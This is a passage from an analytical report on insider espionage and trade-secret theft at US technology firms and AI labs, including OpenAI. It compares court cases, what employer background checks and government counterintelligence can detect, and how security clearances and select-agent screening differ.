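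Ding's case is weak evidence about recruitment by a state. A startup and a venture firm courted or backed him, and he applied to the talent programme seven months after the main uploads ended. If he was seeking state money, he was closer to a volunteer than to a recruited agent, and he would not count as one of the lab's five spies in the worked example. A Justice Department win on appeal would do little to change this, because economic espionage does not require recruitment.

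A recruited engineer with Ding's access could have copied the same files and would probably have been harder to catch, because an intelligence service would be unlikely to let its agent appear on stage in Beijing as the head of a rival company.

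## Other technology-company cases, sorted by the state's proven role

Linwei Ding's conviction is for theft, not for trying to help China, so his case cannot show what a state recruit looks like in an employer's files. Some other prosecutions at technology companies come closer to showing this. Courts have established very different things about the foreign government's role in these cases, though press coverage tends to describe them all as spying. The cases below are ordered from those where a defendant admitted working for a state to those where prosecutors have charged no state role.

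### Ping Li, who admitted working for China

Ping Li, an engineer in Florida, worked for the US telephone company Verizon and later for an international IT firm. In August 2024 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an agent of China without notifying the US Attorney General. That November, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and fined him $250,000.

Li admitted that from at least August 2012 he took requests from officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors called him a "cooperative contact", their term for someone outside China who does research or passes on information for the ministry. Officers asked him about Chinese dissidents and followers of the Falun Gong religious movement in the United States. They also asked about his employer's branch offices in China and, in 2021, about the hacking of American companies. In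 2022 an officer asked him for information about his new employer and for cybersecurity training material, and Li responded the same day.

Li wrote to the officers from anonymous email accounts and travelled to China to meet them. None of this would have created a debt or a court file. A question about foreign travel might have revealed the trips, but many Chinese-born Americans go back regularly.

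A check when Ding was hired would have come three years too early. Li had already been answering the ministry's questions for years when he joined the IT firm, but even a full nuclear-style check would have found a long career at a well-known company. Verizon could have told the new employer only what Verizon knew, just as Florida Power & Light could not have warned the Tennessee Valley Authority about Ching Ning Guey. An AI lab that prefers to hire from other large technology firms runs the same risk.

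The information Li handed over was much less sensitive than an AI lab's training methods. An intelligence service might handle someone with better access more carefully, or choose that person differently. But Li's is the only case here in which a long-serving employee of an American technology company has admitted in court that he worked for a foreign intelligence service.

### North Korean workers and the wrong person's file

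North Korea places its own people in foreign companies. Its IT workers, many of them living in China or Russia, apply for remote jobs under the names of real Americans. A helper in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker's connection appears to come from an American address. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm. Most of the salary goes to the North Korean government.

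One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Her scheme used 68 stolen identities to get work at 309 American businesses, including a Silicon Valley technology company and an aerospace manufacturer, and brought in more than $17 million. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states and said a related scheme had used more than 80 stolen identities at over 100 companies. That November it announced five more guilty pleas and put the number of affected companies at more than 136. The cases may overlap, so these counts can't be added together, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found.

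Courts have mostly convicted the helpers, because the workers stay abroad. The evidence that the North Korean state runs the programme is strong, but it comes mainly from indictments, sanctions and the helpers' guilty pleas. Most of the workers seem to want the wages, but some also take data. According to the June 2025 announcement, one worker accessed export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

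KnowBe4, a security-training company, reported in July 2024 that such a worker had got past its hiring process. The company wanted a software engineer for its internal AI team. It held four video interviews, compared the candidate's face with the photograph on the application, and ran a background check, which came back clean. The candidate had used a real American's identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. As soon as the company laptop arrived, the new employee began loading malware onto it. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert, and its staff cut the machine off about 25 minutes later. KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

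The background check worked normally. A screening firm looks up the history attached to a name, date of birth and social security number, and here that history was accurate but belonged to someone else. A thief who can choose among many stolen identities will choose one with a good history, so a records check probably flags impostors less often than honest applicants (a likelihood ratio below 1).

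Identity proofing deals with this by establishing that the applicant is the person on the documents. Guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, divide it into steps. The employer works out which real person the details refer to, confirms that the documents are genuine and the details correct, and then compares the applicant with the documents, usually by face. An ordinary background check covers the early steps but not the comparison.

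If an impostor gives his own fingerprints and has never been arrested in the United States, the FBI finds no record, just as it finds none for most honest applicants. But fingerprinting does require somebody to appear in person. A worker in northeastern China would have to send a stand-in who resembled the person who did the interviews.

Suppose a lab receives 10,000 applications for remote jobs, 20 of them from impostors, and its identity check fails 80% of impostors and 1% of honest applicants, a likelihood ratio of 80. The check fails 16 impostors and about 100 honest people, so someone who fails has about a 1 in 7 chance of being an impostor, compared with 1 in 250 for the flagged employee in the earlier worked example. The lab can then ask all 116 to come to an office with a passport. This would take honest applicants a morning, and few of the impostors would come.

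Some applicants would still pass, because the real owner of an identity can lend it. Minh Vong, a Maryland man, showed his own driving licence and passport on camera to get software jobs that a man in Shenyang, China, then did for him. Prosecutors linked that man to North Korea. Vong got work at 13 or more companies this way, and one of them assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. A judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison in December 2025. Vong would have passed any identity check at hiring, since he was using his own identity. A lab would need to check again later that the person doing the work is the person it hired, for example by requiring regular days in the office.

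Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, though some of them may have been honest applicants. AI labs are dealing with this too, and Anthropic raised the subject of applicants with false identities in a 2026 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Xiaoqing Zheng and the turbine files

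Xiaoqing Zheng joined GE Power, General Electric's power-station business, in 2008 and worked in New York State on the seals that stop steam or gas from leaking inside turbines. In July 2018 he hid confidential files in the code of a sunset photograph and emailed it to himself. The FBI arrested him the next month.

A jury convicted him in March 2022 of economic espionage, theft of trade secrets and conspiracy to commit both. He received two years in prison. Prosecutors showed that he had interests in turbine-parts businesses in China and linked him to the Thousand Talents Program, China's best-known talent programme. For the espionage counts, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government or a body it controlled. The conviction does not establish that any official recruited him or told him what to take.

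Zheng's case resembles Ding's, except that the jury's finding about intent stood. Under Herbig's categories from the espionage studies, he would probably also count as a volunteer, if he counts as a spy at all.

A records check in 2008 would have come years before the known thefts. Repeat checks every five years would have fallen in 2013 and 2018, but a foreign business that covers its own costs does not appear in an American credit report. A review of foreign ties would have had much more to work with, since a company that sells parts has an address, customers and usually an entry in a business register. GE caught him by monitoring his computer after its security staff noticed encrypted files on it.

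### The engineers charged over files taken to Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted three engineers from San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister Soroor Ghandali. It charged them with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, with theft and attempted theft, and with obstructing justice. The secrets concerned processor security, cryptography, and other subjects.

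According to the indictment, both sisters sent Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform while they worked there. Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company withdrew her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement that she had not shared confidential information outside Google, much as Ding did four months later. Prosecutors say the couple went on to photograph their computer screens, which leaves no record in file-transfer logs. On the night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen, which showed another company's chip secrets. A device linked to her opened the pictures in Iran.

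The charges are theft and obstruction, not economic espionage or acting as an agent of Iran, so convictions on every count would still leave open whether the Iranian government was involved. Taking files to Iran would not show that the couple gave them to its government. They may have wanted the material for their careers, as people who copy files before changing jobs often do.

A criminal or credit search would have been very unlikely to help. The family relationship is more notable, because it gave three people access to several companies at once. The nuclear rule does not cover the occupation of a worker's spouse or sister. A lab that asked about relatives' jobs would find a great many couples who both work in technology.

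After Google withdrew her access, Samaneh Ghandali went on to another technology company, which again had no way to know.

### Xiaolang Zhang, who told his manager he was leaving

Xiaolang Zhang joined Apple in December 2015 and designed circuit boards for its self-driving car project. In April 2018 he took leave after his child was born and travelled to China. When he came back, he told his supervisor that he was resigning to return to China and would work for Xiaopeng Motors, a Chinese electric-car maker now known as XPeng.

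The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in Apple's security staff. They found that his use of the company's network had risen sharply in the days before the meeting. Camera footage showed him carrying a box of equipment out of a lab late on a Saturday evening while he was on leave. He admitted taking circuit boards and a server, and copying files to his wife's laptop. The FBI arrested him at San Jose airport that July as he was about to fly to China. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets. He was sentenced to 120 days in prison and ordered to pay about $147,000 in restitution.

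Prosecutors did not accuse any government of involvement, and they did not charge Xiaopeng. Zhang's case is still comparable to spying because Apple was in the same position as a spy's employer. An employee with nothing against him on file copied valuable designs after more than two years in the job, and Apple learned of it from an attentive manager. His case fits PERSEREC's finding that insiders often act as they leave. A lab that reviewed the network activity of everyone who resigned would catch people like Zhang but miss a recruit who had been told to stay.

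### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

The most recent case, at OpenAI, has not gone to trial. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. On 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was concealed in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September.

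The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He faces a single charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

#### How OpenAI traced the device

An apparently routine security review found the recorder, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026). The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and trace its origin.

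According to the criminal complaint, as reported in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, Alfozan had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where executives met. Between 24 and 30 September, a chatbot account linked to his wife received prompts about building, hiding and remotely accessing a continuous audio recorder. On 5 October a camera photographed him entering the room and looking behind the television. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

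A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) dates the planting of the recorder to 5 October. That is probably the date of the photograph of the defendant looking behind the television, since staff had already found the recorder by then.

#### What his files would have shown

Alfozan was a very good candidate on paper. According to the LinkedIn profile described in Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*, he graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, worked at Meta from 2017 to 2022 and then joined a start-up as founding engineer. He became a permanent resident in 2020. US immigration authorities fingerprint applicants for permanent residence and check them with the FBI, so the government had in effect already run the central part of the nuclear and banking checks.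 He had also lived in the country long enough to have a full credit report. No account of his case mentions an earlier offence or a debt.

The employment check is the only part of the nuclear rule that might have turned up something relevant. In 2023 he became a part-time venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, while doing other work. If he had listed RAED as a current job, a nuclear plant would have had to call it, and RAED would presumably have confirmed that he was a partner in good standing. The rule does not count a foreign employer against an applicant.

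A review of foreign ties would have found more, some of it public. RAED's website lists Prince Khalid bin Bader Al Saud, a member of the royal family, as a partner. La Nación's *Surgen más datos sobre el empleado de OpenAI que puso el micrófono* describes a September 2026 podcast interview in which Alfozan said he and other Saudi engineers in Silicon Valley had formed a group to advise Saudi organisations, including the kingdom's social insurance agency. According to Infobae, he also said that Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince, had inspired him to build his skills in Silicon Valley for an eventual return home.

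Investigators found other ties only after the arrest, when they searched his phone. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family was in frequent contact with him and trying to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). He was also applying to a leadership programme at the Misk Foundation in Riyadh. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), an unsigned local report that quotes the government's filing, dates one exchange to May 2026. The royal contact wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100". If that date is right, the exchange came ten months after OpenAI hired him.

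It is hard to say how OpenAI should have responded in 2025 to what was public about Alfozan. His venture role at RAED was a reason to ask him some questions, but he was open about it, Gulf money has financed much of the AI boom, and OpenAI was apparently dealing with Saudi institutions itself. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, summarising Fortune, says he searched an internal tool for meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with HUMAIN, the state AI company. Those searches, for meetings he had no part in, were a better warning than the venture role, and only OpenAI could see them.

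#### Whether a state was involved

Officials treated the arrest as a national security matter from the start, and the Justice Department's counterintelligence section is helping with the case. Within days of the arrest, an unnamed Middle East specialist told reporters that the Saudi government was almost certainly involved, but this was a guess based on the reasoning that nobody does such a thing unpaid.

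In November, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, which relays reporting by the New York Times. The concession deserves some weight because prosecutors were trying to keep him in jail, and evidence of spying would have helped them. However, the investigation was still open when they said this.

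Nick Parker, a prosecutor, told a hearing on 24 November that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. That can be consistent with the earlier statement, since an engineer may hold secret material for his job without having stolen it. Focal News, citing the government's filing, reports that at least one recording included representatives of a foreign government and that Alfozan had AI-made transcripts sorted by date and content. OpenAI says it has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

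The sorted transcripts suggest that he meant to use the recordings, but they don't show whether he had a buyer or who it was. He could have wanted an advantage in a new job in Riyadh, or material for his own investing. His Saudi contacts make a state's involvement more likely than it would be for an engineer without them, but the contacts could also be innocent, with a government trying to build an AI industry courting a successful citizen. If the state did direct him, the method is odd, because an intelligence service would not ordinarily want its agent's household asking a chatbot how to hide a recorder.

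His lawyers have offered explanations for some of the evidence. Prosecutors pointed to electronic devices in his home, which the defence said monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box. Prosecutors also cited one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The defence said his wife's immigration status required her to leave by then, and he was due to start parental leave a week later.

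#### The dispute over bail

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, and Tse doubted that Alfozan would be risking anything if someone else covered the loss. The consulate had also promised not to issue him travel documents. This help came after the arrest and doesn't prove anything about what happened before it. Consulates do help citizens in trouble, though they seldom make open-ended offers of money.

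Tse changed his mind on 24 November, after the prosecutors' statement about espionage. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel. He ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan himself provides $500,000, and three old friends guarantee the rest. The terms include an ankle monitor, a curfew and a ban on leaving the Northern District of California.

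The next day, the government asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to abandon the United States. The court set a hearing on that motion for 3 December 2026. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### The cases side by side

In this table, "none reported" means only that public accounts mention no earlier offence or disqualifying record. In the Twitter and GE Aviation cases, the government knew before the employer did.

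| Person and employer | Time in the job before the first known act | Known prior record | What exposed the person | State's role as found by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping Li, Verizon and an IT firm | Unclear at Verizon; already helping China when he joined the IT firm | None reported | Unclear | He admitted conspiring to act as an agent of China |
| North Korean worker, KnowBe4 | None; loaded malware when the laptop arrived | None in the stolen identity's file | Security software | No trial; courts have convicted American helpers in other cases |
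| Xiaoqing Zheng, GE Power | Up to 10 years | None reported | Monitoring of his computer | Jury found intent or knowledge that the theft would benefit the Chinese state; no finding that it directed him |
| Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi, Google and others | Unclear | None reported | Google's security systems | None; the indictment does not charge one |
| Linwei Ding, Google | 3 years | None known | News of his Beijing pitch, then network logs | Judge acquitted him of economic espionage; the government is appealing |
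| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Over 2 years | None reported | His supervisor, then network logs and camera footage | None charged |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | About 14 months, on the charge as it stands | None reported | Security review of the room, then camera footage and his bag | None charged; he has pleaded not guilty to interception |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | About a year | None reported | US government | Jury found that he acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia |
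| Unnamed engineer, GE Aviation | Unclear | None reported | Government tip to the company | Jury convicted the Chinese intelligence officer behind the approach; prosecutors did not charge the engineer |

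## What government counterintelligence sees that an employer does not

Twitter and GE Aviation, General Electric's aircraft-engine business, each learned from a government that a foreign state had got close to one of its employees, which neither company had noticed itself. Counterintelligence agencies hold files that no employer may search. They also often start with a foreign intelligence officer and look into whom he has been talking to, whereas an employer starts with its staff and tries to work out which of them might be a spy.

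Starting from a foreign intelligence officer's contacts raises the base rate. Suppose the FBI knows that an officer has been in touch with 20 engineers and has recruited 2 of them. Each engineer in that group has a 1 in 10 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the lab's staff in the worked example.

### The files an employer cannot search

| Source | Who holds it | Possible sign of recruitment |
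|---|---|---|
| Identities of foreign intelligence officers | CIA, FBI, allied services | The "professor" or "investor" an employee meets is an officer using a false name |
| Intercepted communications | National Security Agency, FBI | An officer discusses the employee, or the employee answers an officer's requests |
| Informants and defectors | CIA, FBI | A name, or clues about an unnamed agent's job and travel |
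| Border and visa records | Homeland Security and State Departments | Trips the employee never mentioned, or an officer in the same city on the same days |
| Suspicious-transaction reports | US Treasury | Unexplained payments from abroad, perhaps through a relative |
| Open FBI cases | FBI | The employee's phone number or email address in a file about somebody else |

Many of these signs, such as a trip home or money from family, are weak evidence by themselves. They become informative when combined with what an agency already knows about the person the employee visited or received money from.

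An employer can't buy access to the bank reports and classified intelligence that government counterintelligence can see. Banks are not allowed to tell a customer that they have reported a transaction, and intelligence agencies can share classified information only with people who hold a clearance and need to know it.

### Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

The fullest public account of the Twitter case is an FBI agent's sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019). It contains allegations, and Abouammo is the only defendant who has stood trial.

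Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, came to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship and earned degrees in computer science. Twitter hired him in August 2013 as a site reliability engineer, a job that involves keeping a website running, and sponsored his work visa. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, joined the company that November to help celebrities, journalists and officials in the Middle East use the service.

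The Saudi approach to Abouammo began as ordinary business. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news presenter's account, and Abouammo received the request. In June he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi "entrepreneurs". One of them was an official whom BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter* identifies as Bader al-Asaker, later the head of Mohammed bin Salman's private office. Al-Asaker met Abouammo again in London in December and gave him a luxury watch. Within a week Abouammo had looked up the email address of a prominent critic of the royal family.

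In February 2015 a relative of Abouammo opened a bank account in Beirut, and ten days later al-Asaker wired the relative $100,000. Abouammo moved some of it to his American account in transfers of $9,963 and $9,911. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. That rule doesn't cover wires, but amounts just under $10,000 are a familiar reason for a bank to file a suspicious-transaction report. It is not public whether any bank filed one.

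Alzabarah could look up thousands of users, far more than Abouammo could. He had worked at Twitter for eighteen months when Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi marketing company that worked for the royal family, phoned him in February 2015. On 14 May Alzabarah flew to Washington and back in a day, after telling his wife that a royal office had asked to see him. He went to a house in Virginia leased by a Saudi Interior Ministry employee at the embassy. The FBI could identify the leaseholder partly from State Department visa records.

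A week later he began accessing users' private data, which his job did not require. By 18 November he had accessed more than 6,000 accounts, about 5,500 of them on one day in June. At least 33 belonged to people whose data Saudi police had asked Twitter to release under an emergency procedure for threats to life.

A full nuclear-style check in 2013 would have come before all of this. No public account mentions a conviction or a debt for either man. The scholarship was a foreign tie, but the Saudi government has paid for many students who never spied.

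#### The warning

According to people who spoke to the New York Times, Western intelligence officials told Twitter executives late in 2015 that Alzabarah had grown close to Saudi operatives, who had persuaded him to look into users' accounts. The executives were "caught off guard". Mediaite's *Stunning NYT Report Reveals Saudi Troll Farm, Suspected Saudi ‘Mole’ at Twitter* quotes the Times article. PBS's *How Saudi Arabia Weaponized Twitter to Target MBS Critics* also dates the officials' discovery to 2015, though both accounts may come from the same sources. Wu does not mention who alerted the company.

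Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December. He admitted opening the accounts and said he had been curious. The company took his laptop, put him on leave and escorted him out of the building at about 4:30 p.m. He phoned Almutairi a minute later. The FBI was watching him that evening when an associate collected him in a white car and, while they drove around, the associate's phone called al-Asaker's. Shortly after midnight the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles called him. At about seven the next morning he boarded a flight with his wife and daughter, and he emailed his resignation from the air on the way to Saudi Arabia. (The New York Times reported that Twitter had fired him.)

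The FBI had evidently opened some kind of investigation by then, since agents were following him, but it did not arrest him. Prosecutors filed charges almost four years later.

#### What Twitter could and could not establish

Once it had the tip, Twitter could confirm from its own system records that Alzabarah had accessed the accounts. It found no direct evidence that he had passed the data on, according to The Indian Express.

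The FBI found that evidence in al-Asaker's email account, which it searched with a court's permission. Around midday on 6 June 2015, Alzabarah accessed four users' accounts. About five hours later, al-Asaker saved a note describing the same four users. The note included one user's last login time, which was later than anything Twitter had released to the Saudi police. Twitter could not have matched the note to Alzabarah's activity, because the note was in a foreign official's email account.

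The company had access to other evidence before the warning. Its logs recorded an engineer accessing 5,500 accounts in a day, which should have prompted questions from anyone who saw it, and its legal staff had the list of people the Saudi police were asking about. The engineer kept accessing accounts during an approved month's leave in Saudi Arabia and, while there, connected his Twitter laptop to the network of Almutairi's company. Almutairi had also posted photographs of himself with Abouammo and with Alzabarah on Twitter, though these would have meant nothing to someone who didn't know who he worked for.

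Twitter tightened access to user data after December 2015 and later told BuzzFeed News that it had also changed its training. Former staff had told the site that nobody warned them that foreign governments might approach them. One of Abouammo's former colleagues said that American, British and Israeli agencies also pressed the media team for private information. If he is right, a request from a Saudi official may not have seemed unusual to the team.

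#### Where the case stands

Within a month of landing, Alzabarah was using an email address at al-Asaker's foundation and working on a team that monitored social media for the kingdom. No court has tried him. In May 2019 he still held a valid US visitor's visa, which may have been an oversight or a way to let him return and be arrested.

The FBI interviewed Abouammo at his home in Seattle in October 2018. He said the money was for consulting, went to another room and emailed the agents an invoice he had just made up. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, among other crimes, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing because the trial judge had calculated the victims' losses with an outdated measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter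 Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). He left prison in June 2025.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Abouammo's conviction for the fake invoice. The justices held in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) that the government should have tried that charge in Seattle, where he made the document, and returned the case to the appeals court. The ruling did not affect his foreign-agent and fraud convictions, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, so the jury's finding that he worked for Saudi Arabia stands.

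### The engineer at GE Aviation

In March 2017, an official at an aeronautics university in Nanjing invited a GE Aviation engineer from Cincinnati to give a talk. The engineer's field was composite fan blades and casings, and competitors had not managed to copy GE's. He travelled to China about two months later, reportedly without clearing the talk with GE. His hosts paid his travel costs and a $3,500 fee, and introduced him to a man from a provincial science association.

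Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu provincial arm of China's Ministry of State Security. According to the Justice Department, he had been approaching aviation experts since at least 2013, often by inviting them to speak at a university. Engineers routinely give talks abroad, so GE would have needed to know Xu's real job to see that his invitation to one of its engineers was different.

The FBI approached GE that autumn. Little is public about how it had found the engineer. The FBI may already have been following Xu's bureau, since prosecutors later charged other Jiangsu officers with directing hackers and insiders against French and American aerospace firms.

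The engineer agreed to cooperate, and GE helped the FBI manage the correspondence. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process", and the engineer sent a two-page document that GE had approved. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and the two discussed meeting in Europe during one of the engineer's business trips. Belgian police arrested Xu in Brussels on 1 April 2018. He became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.

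A jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison but returned home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. Prosecutors never charged the engineer, so no court has considered how far he would have gone if the FBI had not intervened. He may have thought he was giving a paid lecture, and Xu asked for documents only after the engineer had begun cooperating.

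### What each company knew

| | Twitter | GE Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the company before the warning | Alzabarah's nationality, visa and leave dates; logs of every account he opened, which nobody seems to have examined | The engineer's job and access; apparently not the talk or the fee |
| Known to a government | His contact with Saudi operatives | That the man he had met was an intelligence officer |
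| Known to the company afterwards | Which accounts he had opened, but not who received the data | Who Xu was and what he wanted |
| What the company did | Confronted and suspended him | Worked with the FBI and kept the contact going |
| Result | He lost access and fled within a day | Police arrested the officer |

The warning to Twitter stopped Alzabarah's access, but only after at least six months, and the confrontation gave him a night to leave. GE's warning came before any known loss, and GE had a cooperative employee. It would be unfair to conclude that GE simply handled its tip better, because Twitter could hardly have left an engineer with access to dissidents' phone numbers in place while the FBI built a case, and it is not clear that anyone asked it to.

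In most of the other technology cases, the company found the problem itself, through software, a supervisor or a security sweep. But courts have established that a foreign government was directing or courting the employee in only three of the cases: Abouammo, GE Aviation and Ping Li, who admitted working for the Ministry of State Security. The FBI brought the GE case to the company. The warning to Twitter was about Alzabarah and came after Abouammo had resigned, and public accounts do not explain how investigators found Abouammo or Li. Companies seem able to notice copying but much less able to notice a relationship with a foreign official, which may involve no copying for months. This conclusion rests on only three cases, and the sample may be skewed because prosecutors can prove a state's role more easily when intelligence started the investigation.

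### How a security clearance differs from a record check

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information. Investigators check criminal and credit records, as a nuclear plant does, but they also ask about what those records leave out.

An applicant for a US security clearance fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. Besides past homes, jobs, arrests and debts, it asks about foreign relatives, close contacts who are foreign nationals, property and business interests abroad, foreign travel and dealings with foreign governments. Lying on it is a crime. For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator interviews the applicant and others, such as neighbours and colleagues, including some the applicant did not suggest. Investigators also query the FBI's investigative files, whereas the fingerprint check at a nuclear plant returns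 only a criminal history.

An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines. Only two, criminal conduct and financial considerations, match the main subjects of record-based screening. Three others are allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. The remaining eight are sexual behaviour, personal conduct, alcohol consumption, drug involvement, psychological conditions, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. "Outside activities" includes working for a foreign organisation, so it would have covered Ding's Chinese startup.

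Cleared staff must report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, and continuous vetting has largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years. The government's automated checks cover criminal, credit and public records and terrorism data. They also cover foreign travel and suspicious financial activity, two of the sources that a private employer cannot search. If a cleared employee had been in Abouammo's position and a bank had reported the Beirut transfers, the report could have raised an alert within weeks.

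The questionnaire still depends on honest answers. Xu also handled Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago who enlisted in the US Army Reserve in 2016 through a programme for foreigners with scarce skills. Ji denied any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years, and hid the contact again in an interview. He was asked the right questions and passed by lying. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent and of lying to the Army. His false answer had given prosecutors an easily proved crime to charge.

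A company cannot order security clearances for its staff, because a government agency has to sponsor them for classified work. Only US citizens qualify, with narrow exceptions. Most of what an AI lab wants to protect is not classified, and many of the people who know it are not US citizens.

### Where the government already screens private workers

For two kinds of dangerous material, Congress has had the government check private employees against its own files, without giving them clearances.

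The closer parallel to espionage is the programme for "select agents", pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and Ebola that could serve as weapons. A university or company that holds them must send the government the names of everyone who needs access, and the FBI carries out a security risk assessment of each person. The statute, 42 U.S.C. 262a, directs the Attorney General to search criminal, immigration, national security and other federal databases.

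The statute bars some people outright, including those with felony convictions and fugitives. The Health Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General, decides whether to bar anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism crimes, of involvement with violent organisations, or of "being an agent of a foreign power". The statute therefore covers suspected spies without requiring a conviction. Its definition of an agent of a foreign power, borrowed from surveillance law, is narrower for citizens and permanent residents, who must generally have knowingly taken part in clandestine intelligence work or similar activity.

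The laboratory learns whether a person may have access, but not necessarily why. A person refused access can ask for a review, but the government may rely on evidence it does not show them. Approvals last at most three years. How often the FBI has stopped someone on the foreign-agent ground does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the screening has ever caught a recruit.

Chemical plants had a weaker version of this screening. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk plants to have workers with access to sensitive areas checked against the federal terrorist watch list. The Department of Homeland Security sent possible matches to law enforcement and did not promise to tell the plant. Like the watch-list checks in the nuclear industry, these checks would not normally have found a foreign government's recruit. They stopped in July 2023, when Congress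 let the programme's authority expire.

The select-agent model could wrongly flag far fewer people than a credit check. Suppose the lab in the worked example could submit all 5,000 names, and the agencies already suspected 1 of its 5 spies and, wrongly, 2 of its loyal staff. The check would flag three people, each with a 1 in 3 chance of being a spy. The records check also found 1 of the 5 spies, but it flagged 250 loyal people. The likelihood ratio is about 500 here, compared with 4 for the records check. These inputs are invented, and the agencies could easily suspect none of the spies.

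### What the agencies miss

Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency all held clearances, and each spied for years while working for an agency that did counterintelligence.

Ames sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989, and a CIA inquiry the next year found Treasury reports of three large currency transactions. Private employers can't see such reports, and the government had these for more than three years before it arrested him.

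Hanssen spied on and off from 1979 to 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph, and it did not follow up when his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, voiced suspicions in 1990. The bureau identified him after buying material from a Russian source. By then it had spent years investigating the wrong man, CIA officer Brian Kelley, whom the CIA kept on leave for more than a year. Counterintelligence also produces false positives, which can seriously harm the people suspected.

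Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she spied for 16 years. A colleague reported his doubts about her in 1996, but she talked her way through the interview that followed. Investigators caught her after the FBI learned that Cuba had an unidentified agent in the government and a defence investigator matched the clues to her.

In all three cases the agencies succeeded when they received information from the foreign side or finally compared information they already had. They have nothing to compare for a recruit whom no source has mentioned and whose handler nobody has identified. If a foreign service approaches an AI researcher through a go-between with no known links to it, a search of every file in the table above could find nothing. Agencies may also know less about AI labs than about the military and intelligence bodies they have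 protected for decades.

### What they keep to themselves

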